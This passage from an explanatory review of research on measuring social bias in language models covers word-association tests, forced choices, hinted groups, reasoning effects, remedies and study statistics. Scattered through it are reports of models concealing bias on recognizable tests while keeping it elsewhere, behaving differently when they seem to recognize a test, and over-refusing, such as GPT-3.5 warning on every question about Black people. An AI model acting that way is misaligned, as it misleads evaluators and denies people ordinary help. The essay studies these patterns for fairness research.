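| Label | Sciences | Arts and humanities |
|---|---|---|
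| Boy | physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology | philosophy, history |
| Girl | biology, chemistry | English, humanities, music, arts, literature |

As in *MIST*, the score runs from −1 to 1:

bias = (sciences labelled "boy" ÷ all words labelled "boy") + (arts labelled "girl" ÷ all words labelled "girl") − 1

The score here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

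Across eight models, all now old, researchers found biases in 19 of 21 areas covering race, gender, religion and health. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar split in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired the negative words with "transgender" and the positive ones with "cisgender".

The test looks like a matching exercise, and its wording can also be ambiguous. "Black" and "white" are colours as well as races, and Bai and colleagues found much stronger bias with those words than with typically Black names.

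### From words to decisions

In the second test, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two tasks or roles. For example, Julia and Ben are married, and one has to lead a workshop on weddings while the other leads one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. It also tended to recommend White applicants for executive jobs and Black applicants for secretarial ones, which is a plainer case of status-downgrading.

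The models refused about 20% of these decisions but none of the word lists. This would be expected if safety training hid the downgrading and a choice between people looks more like a test of prejudice than a word list does. GPT-4 was also fairer when it considered one person at a time, approving of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

To test whether the word score predicts decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt. A one-point rise in the word score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. If half the decisions were discriminatory at a score of 0, then 2.68 ÷ 3.68 = 73% would be discriminatory at a score of 1. The real link may be weaker. Each decision had the same theme as its word list, and the labels GPT-4 had just written were still in its context, so its decisions may have stayed consistent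 with them. Running the two tasks in separate conversations would remove that influence.

### Hinting at a group instead of naming it

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from a standard bias test and replaces the group names with hints. Instead of an old man and a young man, the prompt describes Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. The model must then choose which of them has trouble remembering things. The prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown".

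Eight open-weight models gave the correct answer 87% of the time when the prompt named the groups, but 27% of the time when it hinted at them. Their average bias rose from 0.05 to 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bias was highest for caste, at 0.60, and rose from 0.03 to 0.43 for wealth and poverty. When the hints were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, every model was right at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentences alone didn't cause the errors.

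The three commercial models also guessed more often when the prompt only hinted at a group, but their guesses were much less stereotypical. Bias rose from 0.02 to 0.10 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell slightly in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The explanation that safety training hid the downgrading therefore fits the open-weight models better than the commercial ones.

Even for the open-weight models, a hint may look like a clue in a puzzle. A person told that someone has wrinkles, and then asked who is forgetful, might assume the wrinkles were mentioned to help them answer. That guess still relies on a stereotype, but the prompt encourages it.

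### The same model before and after training

A more direct approach is to compare a base model with the chat model its developer made from it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B. They asked how far the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative qualities, guilt or weapons, and separately had it choose "black" or "white" to go with such words.

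| Test | Base model | Chat model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the negative link | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Gives the negative word to "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training increased the hidden bias by making the model blind to race. They think the chat model reads "black" and "white" in a word list as colours, so it doesn't apply its safeguards on race. They tested this on a smaller Llama by copying its internal representation of these words into a new prompt, which asked whether a missing word referred to race or colour. The chat model leaned towards colour, while the base model leaned slightly towards race. When they replaced the representations with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased answers in the smaller chat model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

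This is good evidence that a safeguard can depend on whether the model recognizes the subject, but weak evidence of hidden racism. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, it may pair the word with unpleasant things because writers use black for mourning and evil. When the researchers used typically Black and White names instead, the chat model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, a bias in the other direction. The base model's figures are also hard to interpret because the model may have followed the instructions poorly and answered partly at random, which would pull both percentages towards 50%.

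### Seven tasks, different results

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Enkrypt AI gave seven newer models about 45,000 prompts in seven kinds of task. They conclude that training shifts stereotypes from recognizable tests to less obvious ones. In their main example, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar, members of a high and a low Indian caste, to lead a temple committee. But it completes "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin".

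The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model makes the stereotypical choice. The table shows four of the tasks. In the roles task, the model invents two people from different groups and gives one of them a lower-status job.

| Model | Direct choice between people | Fill in the blank | Continue a story | Lower-status role to the marginalized person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
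| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Four of the seven models had higher average scores on the openly discriminatory tasks than on the subtle ones, the opposite of what hiding would produce. Some models refused many of the direct choices, but when they did answer, they nearly always picked the stereotypical person. The story task was supposed to be subtle, yet the models mostly avoided the stereotype there. (It offers three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33 rather than 0.5.)

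The wording of two tasks also invites models to report a stereotype. Brahmins have traditionally been "considered pure", so "Brahmin" is an accurate answer. The roles prompt has the model assign jobs "based on common societal perceptions", so Kimi's score of 0.98 may mean only that it followed the instruction. Asking for the best person for each job would be a fairer test.

In the fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative, such as "criminal", but only 3.4% when it was positive, such as "refined". For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. For social class, models refused hardly any prompts of either kind. The gaps for race and caste matter because a model can rank groups without insulting any of them. If it won't call the Dana from the countryside slow but readily calls the Dana from the city sharp, it still ranks the Dana from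 the city higher.

### Does reasoning first help?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word association test on 15 stereotypes with and without this reasoning.

| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
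| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude results are the clearest evidence of a reduction, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two models that may differ in more than reasoning. For Llama, the researchers only added an instruction to think step by step.

The researchers then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral, but writers tend to use "cause" about bad things and "restore" about good ones. Models paired the words accordingly, and reasoning made no reliable difference, so reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, it lets some models recognize a stereotype and apply what they learned in training. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, which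 is easy to recognize as a stereotype, and the smallest on skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

That pattern suggests that the associations survive training and that some models suppress the ones they detect. This suppression can be genuine. A person who notices their own prejudice and sets it aside has treated the other person fairly, provided they also do so when no one seems to be testing them.

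Reasoning can also lead a model into a stereotype. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three small reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size. The reasoning models were less accurate and more biased on questions that gave too little information to answer. In one example, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book a cab with an app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The model first wrote that the text didn't settle this, then generalized about age and technology and chose the grandfather.

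Three people examined the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers. It repeated a stereotype as a justification in 85% of cases and included irrelevant or invented details in 74%. However, switching reasoning off made results worse. One model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 26.1%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on its reasoning for every kind of question.

### What extra reasoning measures

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Lee and Lai studied the length of models' reasoning instead of their answers. They told models either to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or to do the reverse, and counted the tokens (word fragments) each model wrote before sorting a name. In the paper's illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family". In the interview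 *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai compares this to people taking longer over a pairing that comes to mind less easily.

Four of the five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used more tokens for counter-stereotypical pairings in most of the ten tests. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for stereotypical pairings in the tests of race and gender. It also refused 21% of prompts, and 84% of those refusals were of stereotypical pairings, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals were of counter-stereotypical pairings.

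Claude often recognized the test and mentioned "IAT" in about 16% of its reasoning. But it did so mostly with counter-stereotypical pairings, on which it spent fewer tokens, so recognizing the test doesn't explain the reversal in any simple way.

A longer response may show only that a pairing is unusual. All five models, including Claude, also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. A model may use extra tokens to check any instruction that looks like a mistake, whatever the subject. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues more broadly against treating these tokens as human-like thinking. The test for people is also disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions suggesting that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic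 prejudice.

Bias and unfamiliarity are hard to separate completely, since a stereotype is one reason the opposite pairing is rare in text. The token counts are reasonable evidence that associations from the training text survive safety training, but poor evidence that a model has a low opinion of anyone. Longer reasoning also needn't lead to a worse answer. In the study by Luo and colleagues, reasoning length correlated only weakly with whether the answer was correct (between −0.15 and −0.23).

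### Overcorrection

Training can also push a model too far the other way. Chat models described groups more kindly than people did, and more kindly than the one base model in the trait-listing study. Extra praise does little harm in itself, but it makes a model a poor source on what people think. Refusals can do more harm. GPT-3.5 responded to every question about Black people with warnings, which excluded them from a task it carried out for other groups.

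Some models also reverse the usual bias. Bai and colleagues found a bias in favour of gay people on both of their tests. GPT-5.4-mini gave the lower-status role to the marginalized person in only 7% of its answers, so the person from the more privileged group usually got it. If a model did this when asked to staff a real office, it would be downgrading the privileged group, just as Kimi K2 would be downgrading the marginalized one. But GPT-5.4-mini was also going against an instruction to follow common perceptions, which suggests that it detected the stereotype and may not respond the same way to an ordinary request.

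Vedula and colleagues report another reversal, which may come from their choice of questions. When the prompt named people's regions and gave enough information to answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.50, meaning that only 25% of its answers matched the stereotype. If the stereotypical answer were correct for half of these questions, Llama would have got at least 25% of them wrong, and its average accuracy across the six categories would be at most (5 × 100 + 75) ÷ 6 = 95.8%. The researchers report 97%. The correct answer therefore probably went against the stereotype in more than half of the regional questions, so a model could get a negative score just by answering correctly.

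### Remedies

Researchers have tested several remedies on indirect measures or on biased reasoning. Vedula and colleagues tried the first three in the table on their eight open-weight models, using the questions that only hint at a group. Luo and colleagues had models check their own reasoning for repeated stereotypes and irrelevant details, then answer again.

| Remedy | Bias before | Bias after |
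|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| The same instruction plus five worked examples | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Self-review, 7B reasoning model | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Self-review, 8B reasoning model | 0.079 | 0.040 |

Worked examples reduced bias most, but they came from the same data set as the test. The models may have learned that "unknown" is usually the right answer to this kind of question, which would not help them write a fairer reference letter. With the examples, caste bias remained at 0.23, while bias in the other categories fell close to zero. An instruction to reason step by step cut bias by 92% in Qwen3 32B but slightly increased it in Phi-4-mini.

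Other remedies change the model itself. Sun and colleagues' intervention made a model more aware of race, whereas most methods try to remove the unwanted association. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes one such method, which trains a model to forget stereotypes while keeping some examples that contradict them, and adjusts the mixture so that the bias doesn't reverse. The researchers report that it reduced bias without damaging the models' general abilities. The method also transferred between versions of a model, which they take as a sign that biases form in the first stage of training and persist through later ones.

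Self-review lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points when the text contained the answer, perhaps because the models had become too cautious. Luo and colleagues also tried self-review on open-ended writing, using the sentence openings from BOLD. The share of completions that GPT-4o judged free of stereotypes rose from 79.0% to 83.5% in one model and from 75.5% to 80.8% in the other. These gains are modest and depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which may themselves miss polite downgrading.

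## When does a measured difference show contempt?

Suppose a model's stories about country people score 0.2 points lower for competence, on a scale from 1 to 5, than its stories about city people. A researcher could make four claims about this gap, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The outputs differ | A gap larger than the researcher gets by rewording the prompts or running them again |
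| The difference lowers country people | Lower scores for something like ability or honesty when the facts about both characters are the same |
| The lowering recurs | The same direction in other wordings, other kinds of task and decisions |
| It expresses an attitude of the model | A single low opinion that predicts the model's answers to new prompts, and no better explanation for them |

The study of spoken accents supports only the first claim, because its score doesn't show whether anyone got a worse answer. The study of German dialects goes further, since models treated dialect writers as less educated both when matching adjectives to people and when suggesting jobs.

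Even a negative attitude needn't be contempt, since a model could distrust bankers while considering them very able.

### Would any change of wording have done the same?

Models sometimes change their answers when a prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The gender swap had hardly more effect than a paraphrase, but without that comparison it would have looked like evidence of bias.

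The researchers then reanalysed a published study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. Larger edits tend to have larger effects, so they compared each change in gender or style with a paraphrase that altered about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the paraphrase, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

This comparison can also confirm a bias. When models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found that gender had a small but clear effect in a consistent direction. Direction matters for detecting downgrading because a paraphrase should raise Dana's competence score about as often as it lowers it, whereas downgrading should mostly lower it. Counting changed answers can miss such a shift, because if a model's probability of recommending Dana falls from 95% to 85%, its most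 likely answer is still yes.

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who generate one answer per prompt can mistake this random variation for an effect of the prompt. Generating several answers per prompt lets researchers tell the two apart.

### Other explanations for a lower score

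A reliable gap may come from true statements about disadvantage. A model might write that village children often travel a long way to school, which describes their circumstances without implying that they are less able. The output becomes downgrading if it then implies that Dana, who comes from a village, can't read a budget.

Models may make such assumptions without mentioning them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on how price affects the decision to buy a product. When the researchers raised the price from $5 to $8, the model seemed to assume that competitors' prices had changed too. Similarly, changing Dana's home from a city to a village may change the education and work experience the model assumes she has.

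The researcher can test this by giving both Danas the same accounting qualification. If the gap disappears, the model was probably filling in missing facts, which may still be unfair to a Dana who has the qualification but didn't mention it. If the gap remains, a difference in assumed training is a much weaker explanation. But mentioning the qualification may make it affect the model's answer unusually strongly, so the researcher should run the test with and without it.

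The history that people associate with a group can also lower a score. In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) gave three older GPT models 14 requests, such as "Describe a brave leader". Each request had eight versions that named a racial or ethnic group and one that named none. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of the answers was 0.60 for Europeans, 0.35 when the request named no group, 0.28 for Indigenous Australians and 0.27 for Middle Eastern people.

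These scores can't show whether the models portrayed anyone as inferior. Guidetti and Ryan point out that a request about Indigenous Australians is likely to bring up colonization and dispossession, and that text about those subjects is negative even if it praises the people involved. "She fought for years to reunite stolen children with their families" has several grim words, but it describes someone brave and effective.

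The researchers suggest using subjects unlikely to bring up painful history, or recording which answers mention injustice and accounting for this in the analysis. The second method could hide a problem, though. A request for a brave leader gives a model reason to mention history, but the researchers also asked how people celebrate a birthday. A model that wrote about dispossession in response to that question would be reducing people to what others had done to them. Scoring competence and trust separately from sentiment would help, because the sentence about the stolen children would then score high on competence and trust.

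In fiction and role-play, a low opinion of a group may belong to a character. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models linked Straattaal to migrants more strongly when told to answer as someone who doesn't speak it. A researcher can remove the assigned role and, in stories, score the narrator's descriptions separately from what the characters say. To check whether a model is imitating the prompt's style, the researcher can vary the style and the group separately.

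None of these possible causes makes a worse answer harmless. If a model gives Dana a poor explanation of depreciation because it copied her style, she still has a poor explanation. But the cause affects what the researcher can claim and which remedy is likely to work.

### Does the gap survive a change of task?

The form of a question can determine whether a model looks biased. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same material in two forms. Some prompts ask about one person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", and others make the model choose between Mary and James. None of the prompts give enough information to determine the answer.

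On most of the gender tests, the ten main models treated men and women nearly alike when asked about one person at a time, but showed clear preferences when they had to choose between them. The direction depended on the subject. Models tended to give opportunities to women, but relied on stereotypes about women in other questions. When they had to decide whether a man or a woman had made a toxic statement, they usually blamed the man, with scores from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.95 means a model chose the man 97.5% of the time.

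There is good evidence that these models attribute toxic remarks to men when forced to choose, but it would be too broad to say that they are biased against men or against women. The finding concerns men's morality rather than their competence, and forced choices exaggerate slight preferences. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that the difference between the two forms of question disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to answer.

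Reasoning step by step strengthened the preferences in forced choices, although it had reduced bias in some models' word associations. Evaluators therefore need to check whether a difference recurs across more than rewordings of one task. Rewordings can still be a demanding test. In a study Lin describes, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Some models' rankings of human lives also changed with the kind of text they were writing.

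### An indirect test is not an implicit attitude

Researchers often call a result "implicit bias" when they have asked a model about a group only indirectly, but in psychology "implicit" describes the attitude rather than the method of asking. An implicit attitude is usually an evaluation that arises automatically and may conflict with what a person sincerely believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* gives the example of Frank, who believes in equality but might still distrust feedback from women he works with.

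Gawronski (2022) argues that even in research on people, psychologists have confused implicit bias with a biased score on an indirect test, and that such a score isn't itself an instance of implicit bias. In research on models, Lin and Li call implicit bias "unconscious, and automatic", but an indirect test of a model gives no evidence of either property. By contrast, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), later retitled *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, states that its tests aren't meant to suggest human-like mechanisms.

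Oldenhof and colleagues gave people the kind of word-sorting task researchers use on models. In 100 of 160 attempts, people put every Straattaal word with the names associated with migrants and every standard Dutch word with the other names. They probably noticed the two categories and sorted by a deliberate rule, so the task doesn't seem to measure automatic reactions even in people.

Models' word-sorting scores correlated with their direct ratings at .58 to .73, while people's scores on a timed association test correlated with their direct ratings at only .19. The tests differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that word sorting and direct ratings draw on the same associations in models. The correlations may be higher for Straattaal than for other topics, because developers have had little reason to train models to deny its link with migrants. They could be much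 lower for race, where models' direct answers and indirect associations often disagree.

In *Implicit Bias is Behavior*, the psychologist De Houwer treats implicit bias as a kind of behavior, in which people act differently because they react automatically to signs of someone's group. A researcher can observe whether a model's output changes with such signs without deciding what, if anything, the model feels.

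This also avoids a circular explanation. De Houwer, Gawronski and Barnes-Holmes, in *A Functional-Cognitive Framework for Attitude Research*, warn against using behaviour as a stand-in for the attitude that is supposed to explain it. If Dana's low score is the only evidence that a model has a low opinion of country people, that opinion can't also explain the score.

### Can a model have an attitude?

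Lin argues that words like "attitude" mislead unless researchers first show that the words apply to models. A model may produce the same score every time because of a regularity in its training text, so a consistent result doesn't show what the score measures. In one of Lin's examples, a model gives some groups lower competence ratings, and researchers mistake this for an implicit attitude. Models have also agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which is hard to reconcile with having a settled view.

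*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. On one theory, a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model has learned to connect them reliably to those things. But this doesn't show that the model intends anything by them, and the paper finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of intention people attribute to them.

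Other philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that believing something consists in being disposed to act and think in suitable ways across many situations (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Some versions of this view also require conscious experience. On this view, a model that reliably trusted country people with less, explained less to them and gave them lower-status jobs could have a low opinion of them.

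*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) replies to the objection that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts words it learned from text. The researchers point out that neurons also explain people's behaviour, yet few conclude that people have no beliefs. They also argue that one failed test doesn't disprove an ability or belief, since something else may have interfered. They allow that models may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but urge much more caution about conscious experience.

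*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a way to test the dispositional view. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which was deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. From part of the answers, they estimated a single number for how strongly the model believed that a patient had the disease, and used it to predict the other answers. These predictions put about 80% to 95% of cases in the right order for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

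A similar test could show whether "a low opinion of country people's ability" is a useful description of a model's behaviour across tasks. The researcher would estimate one number per group from the model's ratings, then use it to predict who gets senior roles in stories, whose applications succeed and whose questions get simple answers. If the predictions were accurate, the description would be useful. If every task needed a different number, it would be better to describe the tasks separately.

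The opinion might still belong to a single conversation or role rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change as it reasons, so two conversations with the same model may end with different beliefs. A model playing a hostile partisan may also have consistent opinions that disappear when it stops playing the role.

A model's dispositions could justify saying that it treats country people as less able. They don't justify saying that it despises country people, because contempt usually involves a feeling too, unless one accepts a theory on which despising someone is just having such dispositions.

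### A full test

The researcher who found the 0.2-point gap can test it properly by planning the whole study before generating any text. The plan might cover 30 groups, including country people, Christians, atheists, men and women, each with its own comparison group of the same kind. Guidetti and Ryan acknowledge that their categories ranged from continents to the Indigenous people of one country, which makes differences between them hard to interpret. Equal treatment is the right baseline here because the prompts give both people the same record.

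*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers register in advance which tests will count and report every prompt they tried and dropped. Otherwise, they could keep rewording prompts until a difference appeared.

To build the counterfactual pairs, the researcher next writes 40 frames, or prompts with a blank for the group, such as "Introduce Dana, who grew up in ___ and has joined the library board." The frames should cover different tasks and give the same facts about both people in a pair. Each frame also needs a paraphrase, to show how much the scores change when only the wording changes.

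The model then writes 25 texts per frame for each group, or 1,000 texts per group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making the model less random just to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under study. Refusals should be counted separately for each group, as in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026). If a model refused half the requests about one group, the remaining texts might make its treatment of that group look better than it is.

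Raters or a judge model score the texts in random order with the group's name hidden. Hiding the name can also hide insults that depend on it, such as "clever for a country girl", so someone should check for those separately. People also score a sample of the texts about each group, so that the researcher can find and correct judge errors that differ between groups.

For each frame, the researcher subtracts the average competence score for city people from the average for country people. Suppose the 40 gaps average −0.20 and have a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, and the 95% interval are

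standard error = 0.50 ÷ √40 = 0.08

95% interval = −0.20 ± 2 × 0.08 = −0.36 to −0.04

The interval excludes zero, so this gap would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Its p-value is about 0.016, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model treated both groups alike.

Treating the 1,000 texts per group as independent pieces of evidence would make the result look much more certain than it is. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between groups would be only √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045.

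| What counts as independent | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Significant after correction for 30 groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 frames | 0.08 | −0.36 to −0.04 | 0.016 | No |
| 1,000 texts per group | 0.045 | −0.29 to −0.11 | Below 0.00001 | Yes |

The second row is wrong because texts from the same frame share its peculiarities. A frame about farm accounts might favour the country Dana in all 25 pairs, and generating another 25 would only repeat this. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with several questions on each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

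More texts per frame therefore help only up to a point. If repeated texts from one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8, generating 250 texts per frame instead of 25 would lower the standard error from 0.079 to about 0.071. Doubling the number of frames, with 25 texts each, would lower it to 0.056.

The researcher also needs to correct for testing 30 groups. At the usual 5% threshold, a model that treated every group fairly would produce an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 30 = 0.0017. The p-value of 0.016 is nearly ten times that threshold. With the same 40 frames and the same spread, the gap would have to be about −0.27 to meet it. If the true gap were −0.20, the researcher would need just over 100 frames for an 80% chance of detecting it.

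Corrections like this often remove apparent findings. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 comparisons of models given different personas. Five were significant before correction and two afterwards. In *From Minds to Models*, a comparison of Europeans with Indigenous Australians had a p-value of 0.005, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data. Correcting for the 36 possible comparisons gives 0.005 × 36 = 0.18. The overall difference between groups was also no longer significant when they analysed the ranks of the scores instead of their values.

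As an additional check, *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) used a less strict method that limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results. With this method, the gap for country people could count as statistically significant if many other groups also had small p-values.

A gap that fails the correction doesn't show that the model treats country people fairly, since the interval still includes gaps as large as −0.36. To claim equal treatment, the researcher would have to decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, such as those within 0.10 of zero, and then find that the whole interval lies inside that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind. It also compares two sets of outputs from the same model, which should show no difference. Here, the researcher could compare two batches of texts about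 city people.

The best next step is to write a new set of frames and use them to test only the gap for country people, since a single planned test needs no correction for 30 groups. If the gap recurs, the researcher can check whether it affects a decision by having the same model assess applications for the library's finance committee, with the country and city applicants' records swapped. The model should see some applications one at a time and others in pairs.

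A weak link between the competence scores and these decisions might only mean that the scores are noisy. According to Lin, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If repeated measurements of competence correlated at only .40, their correlation with the decisions could be at most √0.40 = .63, even if the decisions were measured perfectly. But if a reliable gap in the texts never affected who got the job, the researcher could claim that the model describes country people as less able, but not that it appoints them less often.
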